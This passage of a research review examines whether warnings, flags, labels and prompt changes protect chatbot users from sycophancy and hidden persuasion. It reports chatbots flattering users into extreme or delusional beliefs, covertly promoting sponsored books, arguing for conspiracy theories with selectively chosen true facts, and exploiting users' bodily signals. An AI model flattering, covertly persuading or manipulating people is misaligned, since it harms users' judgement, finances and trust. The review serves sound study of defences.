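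Similar problems appear in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* covers three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Batista and Griffiths, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues report that Marvel and Ju (2026), in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, also found that warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophancy causes.

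### Labels on sponsored books

Warnings can also fail when a chatbot promotes products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular ebook readers each choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored. Some people used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models.

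| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

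The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a person named as promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

The warning and labels together reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, not a statistically significant difference. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 12. Persuasion had raised the rate 34.4 points above the neutral chatbot's, so the warning and labels removed about a sixth of its effect. The largest reduction in the interval would be a little over a third.

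This result matters for flags as well as warnings, because a "Sponsored" label appears right beside the item it concerns. But the label gives much less information than a DISARM flag. It shows that someone paid for the book's position, but not that the chatbot has slanted its description, and people may reasonably think that a sponsored book could still be a good read. Salvi and colleagues suggest that this also explains why the labelled group's detection score was so low, because people saw the labels but may not have thought of sponsorship as bias.

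It's less clear that the influence was undue. After choosing, people could swap their book for $1, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep it as anyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, including the labelled one. Between 30% and 39% had kept their book at first, so most of those who had kept it still did after the reveal. A mediocre novel does little harm, though, and the saver might feel differently on learning why a chatbot had recommended a volatile fund.

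In the last row of the table, the covert chatbot sold fewer sponsored books than the openly persuasive one but far more than the neutral one, and only 14.6% of its users noticed any bias. A company worried about complaints might accept fewer sales than open persuasion would bring so that few users notice the bias.

### A rational user who knows about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues make a theoretical case that knowing about sycophancy isn't enough to prevent delusional spiralling, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave someone dangerously confident in an outlandish belief. Their cases include Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but carried on spiralling.

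Chat logs from such cases contain a lot of flattery. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user, for example by saying an idea was worth billions.

A spiral doesn't require careless thinking, since some of Chandra and colleagues' perfectly rational simulated users fell into one too. Suppose such a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

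1. The user voices an opinion, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" with a probability equal to their belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts. Each supports the truth with a probability of 60% and the falsehood with a probability of 40%.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
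4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

A naive user assumes that every reported fact is true and chosen at random. Each fact that supports the falsehood therefore multiplies the user's odds on it by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each fact that supports the truth divides those odds by 1.5. If the user starts at 50%, one fact supporting the falsehood raises their belief in it to 60%. Twelve more facts supporting the falsehood than the truth raise it past 99%, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

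Spirals happen less than 1% of the time with an impartial chatbot (π = 0) and half the time with a fully sycophantic one (π = 1), where the outcome depends on which opinion the user voices first. Even at π = 0.1, they are significantly more common than at π = 0. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that real models are sycophantic in 50% to 70% of cases.

Suppose the chatbot can't invent anything and must choose one of its two true facts. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic chatbot can support them unless both facts point to safety, so it succeeds 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. If the user says that vaccines are safe, it reports a fact for danger only when both facts point that way, which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time. For a user who gives the falsehood a probability b:

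chance that the next fact supports the falsehood = 0.64b + 0.16(1 − b) = 0.16 + 0.48b

At b = 50%, 40% of the facts the user hears support the falsehood, the same as with an impartial chatbot, so the user tends to drift back towards the truth. But once b passes about 71%, more than half of the facts support the falsehood. Hearing three more facts for the falsehood than against it is enough to take a user from 50% past that point. From there, the conversation tends to strengthen their false belief, even though every fact is true.

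The simulation's informed users know everything about how the chatbot works except the value of π, and at first they treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is roughly the position of someone who has fully understood a warning.

When π is between 0.1 and 0.5, they still spiral significantly more often than they would with an impartial chatbot. Above that, spirals become rarer, because users can recognize constant agreement as sycophancy. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to handle, since ignoring it completely would mean ignoring real information. Developers who reduce a chatbot's sycophancy from blatant to moderate could therefore make it more dangerous to well-informed users, at least if it can still invent facts.

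However, the argument is a weaker case against warnings than it may seem, because the simulated warning removes nearly all of the risk from a highly sycophantic chatbot, which misleads naive users up to half the time. If an ideal informed user starts out 50% sure and understands the chatbot correctly, a general result in probability theory limits the chance that they ever become 99% sure of a falsehood to 1 in 99, averaged over the values of π they thought possible. Chandra and colleagues describe some of the remaining increases in risk as small, but argue that small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots.

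In the model, even a user who understands sycophancy perfectly isn't completely safe. The bigger problem for warnings is that real people don't update their beliefs as the informed user does. Studies that Chandra and colleagues cite found that some people who notice sycophancy become more sceptical, while others accept it or even like it. One of them described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

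### Changing what the chatbot writes

The simplest change is to instruct a model not to be sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested this on six models with yes-or-no debate questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. They asked each question with an added remark leaning towards yes and again with one leaning towards no, then scored the model:

S = log₁₀(share of "yes" answers when the user leans yes ÷ share of "yes" answers when the user leans no)

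The remark contains no evidence, so it shouldn't affect the answer. A model that ignores it scores 0. A model that answers yes 80% of the time when the user leans yes and 40% of the time when the user leans no scores log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A negative score means the model tends to contradict the user.

The instruction was unreliable. It made Meta's Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and pushed Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 towards contradicting users. It also helped least when the user sounded most certain, which is when models are most likely to agree.

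Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with a longer procedure. Before answering, the model had to identify what the user was suggesting, consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and work out an answer from general knowledge. Llama's score for moderately confident users fell from 0.97 to 0.07. This means it went from being about nine times as likely to say yes when the user leaned yes to about 1.2 times as likely.

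Under the same procedure, Claude Haiku's score for very confident users was −0.37, so it said yes less than half as often to users who leaned yes as to users who leaned no. A model like that would talk people out of good plans as well as bad ones. The procedure also takes more time and money because the model writes more before each answer. It doesn't seem to make models ignore real evidence, though Bhalla and Gligorić checked this only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

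An easier method is to turn the user's statement into a question. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote matched questions and statements about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and gave them to three models. Questions produced almost no sycophancy. Statements scored 24 percentage points higher, according to the summary by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where the researchers did the work. Models were most sycophantic when users said they were convinced of something.

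The researchers then had a model rewrite each statement as a question before answering it. If the saver wrote "I'm convinced I should put everything into one cryptocurrency", the model would answer "Should someone put all their savings into one cryptocurrency?" This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic did. It worked best when a separate model did the rewriting, perhaps because the answering model's input no longer showed how convinced the user was.

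These tests used single messages written by researchers, and other AI models graded the answers. Real users reveal their hopes over many turns, and one rewritten sentence may not hide them. Neither *SWAY* nor *Ask don't tell* measured whether anyone's beliefs changed.

Changing a model's training is another option, but it can fail too. *Inoculation prompting* trains a model on prompts that explicitly request a bad behaviour, so that the model won't show the behaviour when nobody requests it. In a test about greatest common divisors, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that this method rarely taught models to correct a user's false claim. To help the user, a model has to give the right answer as well as stop agreeing with the wrong one.

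### Neutral and challenging chatbots

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) measured effects on people by assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives, and a second AI step removed any validating language from its replies. The challenging chatbot questioned the user's reasoning.

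After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. These effects are small, but the study was short.

People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who talked to the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who talked to the neutral one, which didn't praise them. Cheng and colleagues also observed that people often take neutrality as approval. Together, these findings suggest that a chatbot may have to disagree openly to reduce overconfidence.

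Many users wouldn't choose such a chatbot. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three without knowing which was which, then picked one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues conclude that letting users select a chatbot's style won't solve the problem.

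### Restricting a chatbot to the truth

The largest measured benefit to people's beliefs comes from the conspiracy theory experiments by Costello and colleagues. In one experiment, a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.7 points. OpenAI's standard safeguards did little to prevent this, since the ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points in a second experiment, which was not significantly less.

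In a third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers also told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The average rise in belief when it argued for conspiracy theories shrank to 4.8 points, but it still lowered belief by 11.2 points when it argued against them, about as much as before. Because these were separate experiments, differences between the participants could explain some of the change, but probably not most of it.

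Much of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the chatbot was supposed to argue for the conspiracy theory but didn't really do so. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The chatbot often began by supporting the theory, then stopped supporting it as it presented accurate facts.

When the chatbot did keep arguing for the conspiracy theory, the truth rule helped less. Costello and colleagues report a 67% reduction compared with the ordinary version, but this doesn't fit their other figures. If 15% of conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and the overall average was a rise of 4.8, the remaining conversations must have raised belief by about 8 points. That is roughly 67% of the 11.9-point rise with the ordinary version, so the reduction was probably about a third.

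The chatbot did this with claims that averaged 90 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 91 for those it used to debunk conspiracy theories, so a fact-checker would find little to correct. It picked suggestive facts and left out their context, as the factual chatbot did in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. Similarly, a truthful chatbot could tell the saver about a volatile fund's best year and never mention its worst.

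### When the provider is the problem

The main reply from people who favour warnings and flags is that all of these changes need the cooperation of whoever controls the model. This is a strong reply, because the provider may be the source of the influence.

Salvi and colleagues describe the commercial pressure on AI companies. Models are expensive to run, usage is growing faster than revenue, and companies that once called advertising in chatbots a last resort are now trying it. A company that profits from steering the saver towards a fund has no reason to add a rule that stops its chatbot from doing so. Costello and colleagues warn that if designers instruct their models to mislead people, the models will comply and probably succeed.

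Providers may not intend their chatbots to be sycophantic, but they have weak incentives to fix the problem, because people trust flattering chatbots more and are more likely to return to them. Cheng and colleagues therefore want regulators to require sycophancy tests before a model is released. This requirement would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation, because an inspector can ask every model the same questions and count how often each one sides with users who are in the wrong.

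Providers sometimes act voluntarily. Dubois and colleagues found GPT-4o notably more sycophantic than the newer GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the difference may reflect deliberate training against sycophancy. But users can't count on providers to do this, and they can't easily check whether they have.

Some of these changes don't need the provider. The saver can ask "Is this a good plan?" instead of announcing the plan. In the more effective version of the rewriting method, a separate model turned the statement into a question, so a browser tool could do the same before the message reached the chatbot. This might reduce flattery from a chatbot whose maker had no interest in fixing it. It wouldn't counter a hidden sales target, because the chatbot would still answer a neutral question about the fund with a sales pitch.

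## Does the timing matter, or only the message?

Anyone who builds a tool to protect the saver from a hidden sales pitch has to decide what it shows and when. The tool could show a card before the chat, stating that the chatbot earns a commission on certain funds and may claim that an offer is about to close. Or it could show the same card beside that claim when the chatbot makes it.

The case for waiting is that by the fourth reply the saver may have forgotten the card, or may not connect it with a friendly remark about what other investors are doing. A sceptic would reply that DISARM's flags look better than a disclaimer only because they name a tactic and a motive in fairly alarming terms, and that the same words on an opening screen might work just as well.

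If only the message matters, designers and lawmakers can concentrate on writing better notices, which don't need software to read the conversation. If timing matters too, someone has to build software that can detect undue influence as it happens.

Timing could also favour the early notice. In the older forewarning experiments, people used the gap between the warning and the message to think of counterarguments, and a flag that appears after the persuasive sentence leaves no such gap. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded the same warnings much more when they interrupted a task than when they appeared at a quieter moment.

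### Same moment, different words

The best evidence that the message matters comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. Their intent disclosure roughly halved persuasion, while their identity label had no measurable effect. Both messages appeared in the same kind of card and banner at the same points, so timing can't explain the difference. The disclosure reduced persuasion on both the more and the less persuadable half of their 60 issues.

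Stronger wording doesn't always help, though. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* also kept the timing fixed and changed only the text of a banner. The blunter banners made people trust the chatbot less but had no significant effect on how right people felt they were in their own conflicts.

Neither experiment varied timing, so neither can show whether it also matters. Testing this would require presenting the same words at two different moments. No published chatbot trial appears to have done exactly that, though AI Watchdog comes closest.

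### A briefing or a barking dog

AI Watchdog is a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when its software detects manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it on 150 Americans in five groups of 30. Each participant used a chatbot running on GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris, then to research the pros and cons of social media for a work presentation.

The researchers planned the manipulation, and GPT-4o chose the exact words. At ten fixed points, the chatbot had to flatter the user, favour a brand, claim a human memory or sensation, introduce a topic nobody had raised, or encourage something unwise. Two of the researchers later checked a sample, and each found manipulation in 88% of the replies that were supposed to contain it.

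Participants made a decision after each manipulative reply. In the Paris task, the chatbot described one hotel warmly and another in a single flat sentence. The hotel it favoured cost more and had lower Google ratings, which participants could look up. Choosing that hotel counted as complying. For most of the other decisions, complying meant accepting the chatbot's suggestion.

| Group | Protection | Average compliance | Corrected p-value against control | Manipulative replies users flagged |
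|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 71.7% | – | 3.7% |
| Briefing | Read definitions of the five patterns before starting | 60.0% | 0.073 | 10.0% |
| Briefing with drafting | Also wrote an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% | 0.073 | 10.7% |
| Dismissible alert | The dog barked, named the suspected pattern and asked a question about the exchange | 53.7% | 0.004 | 4.3% |
| Forced reply | Same alert, but users had to type an answer to continue | 63.0% | 0.147 | 0.7% |

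The dismissible alert was the only design that differed significantly from the control, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that forced replies would protect people best. People with dismissible alerts went along with the chatbot in about 5.4 of ten decisions, compared with 7.2 in the control group. The gap was larger for the overpriced hotel, which 15 of 30 people in the control group chose, compared with 4 of 30 with dismissible alerts.

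An alert beat the control group and a briefing didn't, but this doesn't show that timing matters. The difference between the alert and the briefing was 6.3 percentage points, which was not significant. The standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points in the briefing's favour to 17 in the alert's.

The trial had two upfront designs and two that acted during the conversation, so it also allows a broader comparison. Average compliance was 59.7% across the two briefing groups and 58.4% across the two alert groups, a gap of 1.3 points with an interval from roughly −6 to 9. On this measure, timing made little or no difference, although the two pairs don't match perfectly because the drafting exercise and the forced reply are different tasks.

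The alerts also had advantages besides timing. People in the briefing groups read general definitions once. Judging by the detector's error rates, people with dismissible alerts would have seen about 13 of them. Each included the name of one pattern and a question about the exchange they had just had. If the alerts are better than the briefing, repetition or specificity could be the reason.

An alert just before a choice between two hotels is also a strong hint about which hotel the researchers consider wrong. Some people may have followed that hint without thinking about the chatbot at all. A briefing at the start is a much weaker hint.

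### What thirty people per group can show

Compliance had a standard deviation of about 20 points within each group. With 30 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was at least about 14 or 15 points. Correcting for the ten possible comparisons between groups lowers that chance. Detecting a true difference of 6.3 points would take about 160 people per group.

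Only the dismissible alert therefore shows a clear benefit, and even that estimate of 18 points (interval about 8 to 28) is probably too high. When a small trial tests several designs, chance often inflates the measured benefit of the one that passes the significance test.

Missing answers add some uncertainty because Poonsiriwong and colleagues counted all 54 blanks among the 300 final decisions as resistance to the AI. If one group left ten more blanks than another, its compliance rate would look 3.3 percentage points lower for that reason alone.

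Compliance was also a secondary outcome. The primary outcome was whether people clicked a flag icon beside messages they thought were manipulative, and 120 of the 150 never did. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they flagged (p = 0.059) or in how much manipulation they reported afterwards (p = 0.39).

The group that resisted the chatbot most reported slightly less manipulation than any other group, at 3.12 on a seven-point scale. Alerts may change people's choices without making them think much about manipulation, which is roughly what Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest. But clicking a flag is a poor measure of whether people noticed manipulation. Participants got nothing for flagging, they were busy planning a trip, and the alerts already pointed out the problems to those who received them.

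The briefing groups flagged the most, but still only about one manipulative reply in ten. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that designers use both a briefing to teach the patterns and light alerts to influence the choice.

### Training people, then reminding them

Research on misinformation offers some support for combining training with a reminder. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 participants. The headlines were based on real examples of true and false news, and only some used emotionally manipulative wording, so the researchers could measure participants' ability to tell true from false separately from their ability to spot manipulation.

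A video about emotional manipulation helped people recognise it, but made them no better at telling true headlines from false ones. When the researchers paired the video with an accuracy prompt, people did get better at this, because they believed more of the true headlines.

The prompt came with the training, not with each headline, and according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, it came before the video. Everything that helped people was therefore upfront, so the result isn't evidence that reminders work because they arrive at the right moment. It shows that what an advance lesson says can decide whether it improves judgement, which supports the sceptic who thinks only the message matters.

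Two other studies suggest that timing does matter. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, researchers showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 Instagram users in the UK. Of 806 quiz respondents, those shown the video were 21 percentage points more likely to identify manipulation in a headline than those who weren't, and the effect lasted five months. Wang and colleagues also used a video about emotional manipulation, but then let people scroll through a simulated feed of 80 or 120 posts. The video had almost no effect on how long they spent on emotional posts or whether they engaged with them.

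One difference is that a quiz question tells people to look for manipulation, while a feed doesn't. People may keep a lesson for months and still not use it until something reminds them. (The outcomes also differ, since someone can recognise an emotional post as manipulative and still want to read it.)

If that explanation is right, the saver needs a reminder during the conversation, but the reminder doesn't have to be based on the latest reply. A line such as "Is anything here rushing you?" could appear after every third reply, which would give the benefit of timing without a detector.

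### Telling people afterwards

Timing seems to matter too. If the saver learned about the commission after the chat, they could discount whatever it had influenced, but people seem to do this only partly. After Smith and colleagues revealed the chatbot's aim at the end of the DISARM trial, people who had seen no flags still rated its advice better than the flagged group did on all five measures, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations. Participants didn't rate the original statement again, so the trial can't show how much of the 15-point shift in belief remained after the reveal. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people who had kept a sponsored book still kept it after learning about the sponsorship.

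A late message can work better when it answers what the chatbot said. When Costello and colleagues gave misled participants a corrective conversation with a second chatbot, belief in the conspiracy theory fell below its level before the experiment. This took much more than a disclosure, because the second chatbot had to use facts to rebut the specific claims participants had heard. For the saver, the equivalent would be an honest adviser who went through the volatile fund's record, ideally before the saver bought any of it.

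*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied a more unusual kind of hidden influence, in which a chatbot adapts to people's bodily signals. In the study, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations, each on a different topic, with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received the measurements and was told to guess the person's state and adapt its tone. In the first of these two, people didn't know the chatbot had the measurements. The second came after the researchers told everyone, halfway through the session, that it could read these signals.

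The measurements seemed to help the chatbot persuade people. People moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without. After the announcement, ratings of its persuasiveness fell from about 3 to 2 on a seven-point scale, but people's opinions moved towards its position about as much as before.

This is only weak evidence about telling people afterwards. The announcement came after the second of four conversations, and nobody rated the first two topics again afterwards. Because everyone heard it at the same point, tiredness or a change of topic could also explain the lower ratings. Still, the pattern resembles the one for sycophancy warnings, in which people thought less of the chatbot but didn't resist it more. The disclosure named a method without showing where the chatbot had used it, and one participant who knew about the signals said, "I couldn't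 really tell what it was doing with it."

*The disclosure dilemma* (2025) compares early and late disclosure more directly, though with public health messages instead of conversations. It told some of its 1,500 participants at the start that an AI had produced the message, and told others afterwards. Early disclosure made the message less credible, and people retained 17% less of its information, but the institution behind it kept its credibility. Late disclosure substantially damaged trust in the source. So timing can affect whether people doubt the message or its source. This gives an honest institution a reason to disclose early, even though people will find the message less credible and remember less of it. The experiment doesn't show which timing would better protect people from a message meant to mislead them.

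### The main trials side by side

The table compares the main designs on the four features that distinguish a warning from a flag.

| Design | Timing | Repetition | Specificity | Effort | Type of influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand: warning | Before | Once | General; one version named the AI's side | Reading | Political persuasion | Shift 2.1 points smaller, reported as 48% |
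| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr: identity label | Before and during | Constant | Only that it is an AI | Ten-second wait | Political persuasion | No measurable effect |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr: intent disclosure | Before and during | Constant | Goal, method and instructions | Ten-second wait | Political persuasion | Shift 6.8 points smaller than with the label |
| *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*: sycophancy banners | During | Constant | General | None | Sycophancy | No significant effect on users' view of their conflict |
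| Salvi and colleagues: warning and "Sponsored" labels | Before and during | Warning once, then a label on each promoted book | Marks the item | None | Product promotion | 55.5% chose a sponsored book, against 61.2% (not significant) |
| Smith and colleagues: DISARM | During, from the third reply | Each manipulative reply | Phrase, tactic and aim | One compulsory notice and tutorial, then optional | Hidden harmful aim | Shift 12 points smaller, or 78% |
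| Poonsiriwong and colleagues: briefing | Before | Once | Five patterns | Reading | Five scripted patterns | 60.0% compliance, against 71.7% (not significant) |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues: dismissible alert | During | Each detected reply | Suspected pattern and a question | One click | Five scripted patterns | 53.7% compliance, against 71.7% |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues: forced reply | During | Each detected reply | Suspected pattern and a question | Typed answer | Five scripted patterns | 63.0% compliance, against 71.7% (not significant) |

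No two rows differ only in timing. The identity label and the intent disclosure differ only in specificity, and the last two rows differ only in effort. Most other pairs differ in several features at once, and often in the type of influence too. For instance, DISARM did far better than the sycophancy banners, but it was tested on a chatbot that pushed people towards something new, and the banners on one that agreed with them.

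### Why 78% and 48% don't belong on one scale

DISARM's 78% for flags and the 48% that Orchinik and Rand reported for their warning were calculated differently, so they can't be compared directly to judge whether flags work better than warnings. The 78% is one average divided by another, and the same calculation gives only 24% for the warning.

The two trials' percentages wouldn't be comparable even if they were calculated with the same formula, because each depends on how far the chatbot moved unprotected people. Smith and colleagues deliberately used the eight statements that had produced the largest shifts in an earlier experiment. Extreme ratings also drift without any persuasion, and both trials' figures may include that drift.

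Suppose this drift accounted for 3 points of the shift in each trial. The chatbot would then have moved DISARM's unprotected group by 12.3 points, and the flags would have prevented 12.0 of them, or 98%. The political chatbots would have moved people by 5.4 points, and the warnings would have prevented 2.1, or 38%. Both percentages are much higher with this correction, even though the protections' effects in points are the same. Neither trial included a neutral conversation to measure how much drift to subtract.

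Even without this problem, the 78% is imprecise. Sampling error in the two group averages gives it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 98%, compared with 37% to 60% for Orchinik and Rand's estimate.

AI Watchdog, another in-conversation design, used dismissible alerts that reduced compliance from 71.7% to 53.7%, a relative fall of 25%. Many of the chatbot's suggestions were harmless, so people might reasonably have accepted them even if they had spotted every trick. The alerts therefore aren't necessarily worse than a four-sentence warning, even though a ranking by percentages would also put them last.

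### An experiment that would separate them

To isolate timing, researchers would need one chatbot with a fixed plan of manipulation, as in the AI Watchdog trial, so that they could write the protective cards in advance. One card might read, "This assistant earns a commission on some funds. It may say that an offer is about to close." This wording would make sense before or during the conversation.

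People who talked to this chatbot would be in one of three groups:

- **No protection:** they would see only neutral cards, such as tips on using the chat window.
- **Before:** they would read three protective cards at the start and three neutral cards during the conversation.
- **During:** they would read the neutral cards at the start, then one protective card after each of three manipulative replies.

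Everyone would have to keep each card open for the same length of time, and the neutral cards would give all three groups the same interruptions. Timing would matter if the during group moved less far towards the chatbot's aim than the before group. If both moved equally far, the effect would come from the message rather than its timing.

Three more groups would see the same cards with a helpful version of the chatbot, to test whether either timing makes people turn down good advice.

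A card that appears right after a particular reply suggests that something is wrong with that reply, even if the text doesn't mention it, so timing and specificity are hard to separate completely. Adding a seventh group that sees the protective cards after ordinary replies from the manipulative chatbot could help. If the cards worked just as well there, people would need only a reminder, not a sign of which reply to distrust, and a simple timer could replace the detector.

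The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference researchers want to detect. Suppose timing accounted for the whole gap between 78% and 48%, and the chatbot moved unprotected people by 15.3 points, as in the DISARM trial. The better design would prevent 11.9 points of movement and the worse one 7.3, a difference of about 4.6. Individual shifts in that trial had a standard deviation of about 24 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

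people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 24² ÷ 4.59² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Six groups would need about 2,600 people. Halving the difference would quadruple the number per group, to about 1,700.

A sceptic who expects no difference would need an equivalence test like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, which requires slightly more people. If timing truly made no difference, the test would need about 470 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 4.6 points in either direction.

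A weaker chatbot would require a much larger experiment. If it moved unprotected people by only 8.4 points, as in Orchinik and Rand's trials, the same 30-percentage-point gap would amount to 2.5 points, and each group would need about 1,400 people.

But the six-group version would be affordable with a chatbot as persuasive as DISARM's. Orchinik and Rand's two experiments had 3,208 participants in total, and the trial of sycophancy banners had 2,610. Smith and colleagues paid $14 an hour for a 30-minute session. At that rate, paying 2,600 people would cost about $18,000, plus the recruitment platform's fees.

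## Do these measures leave good advice intact?

A warning about hidden motives might stop the saver from buying the volatile fund. But the same warning might also appear above an honest chatbot that suggests paying off a credit card before investing. If the saver discounts that suggestion too, they will keep paying interest, and the warning will have cost them money.

Supporters of warnings and flags can argue that suspicion makes people check what they read, and that good advice holds up when checked. Sceptics think most people don't check and instead believe everything a little less, so a measure that halves harmful influence may also halve useful influence.

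### Caution and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates these two possibilities. Suppose the saver judges how sound each piece of advice seems and follows any that seems sound enough. Good advice usually seems sounder than bad advice, but a confident sales pitch can seem sounder than an awkward truth. Wherever the saver sets the threshold, they will follow some bad advice and reject some good advice.

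General caution makes the saver harder to persuade, so they follow less advice, both good and bad. With better discrimination, the saver can tell good advice from bad more easily, perhaps because they have looked up how the fund did in its worst year. They can then reject more bad advice without rejecting more good advice.

To find out which has happened, researchers have people answer a question, show them advice that disagrees with their answer, and let them answer again. Some of the advice has to be good and some bad. Two shares then describe how people used it:

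share corrected = wrong first answers corrected after good advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by good advice

share kept = right first answers kept after bad advice ÷ all right first answers followed by bad advice

The first measures useful reliance. Subtracting the second from 100% gives overreliance. When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far people moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

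Suppose 40 savers choose between an index fund and a volatile fund, and the index fund is the better choice for all of them. Initially, 20 choose the volatile fund, and an AI recommends the index fund. Fourteen of them switch, so the share corrected is 70%. The other 20 initially choose the index fund, and the AI recommends the volatile one. Eight keep their choice and 12 switch, so the share kept is 40% and overreliance is 60%.

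Another 40 savers see a warning first. Of the 20 with good advice, 10 switch, as do 8 of the 20 with bad advice. Overreliance falls from 60% to 40%, but useful reliance also falls, from 70% to 50%. With or without the warning, people follow good advice 10 percentage points more often than bad advice, so the warning makes them more cautious but hardly any better at telling the two apart.

The savers also decide how much to invest. One plans to invest $1,000, gets advice to invest $3,000, and settles on $1,500. The weight of advice is (1,500 − 1,000) ÷ (3,000 − 1,000) = 0.25. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it completely would give 1. Whether a low weight is good depends on whether $3,000 was a sensible amount.

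General caution can still be worthwhile if enough of the advice is bad. The warning in this example made people 20 percentage points less likely to follow both good and bad advice. If 90 of every 100 recommendations were good, the warning would stop people from following 18 good ones and 2 bad ones. That would be worthwhile only if following a bad recommendation did more than nine times as much harm as missing a good one. If 90 of the 100 were bad, it would stop people from following 18 bad ones and only 2 good ones. A warning that makes sense on a chatbot known to have a sales target could therefore do harm if it were shown on every chatbot.

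### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a missing answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, by Bo, Wan and Anderson, tested three protections with both good and bad advice. Its 400 American participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They answered each question by themselves, read advice prepared with GPT-4o, and answered again. Good answers earned them a small bonus both before and after the advice.

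One group saw ordinary advice, which recommended an answer and explained it. A second saw the same advice with a sentence reminding them to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth saw reasoning that implied an answer but left them to draw the conclusion themselves.

The table shows how often people followed the advice when it differed from their first answer. Advice counts as "good" if it would have improved their answer and "bad" otherwise. For the jars, following means moving more than halfway towards the AI's estimate.

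| Advice shown | LSAT: followed good advice | LSAT: followed bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| With highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| With implied answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT questions, highlighting cut overreliance by 18 points and useful reliance by 14, while implied answers cut them by 19 and 8. Both drops in overreliance were statistically significant, but neither drop in useful reliance was, so the evidence here that these measures reduce useful reliance is weaker than the evidence that they reduce overreliance.

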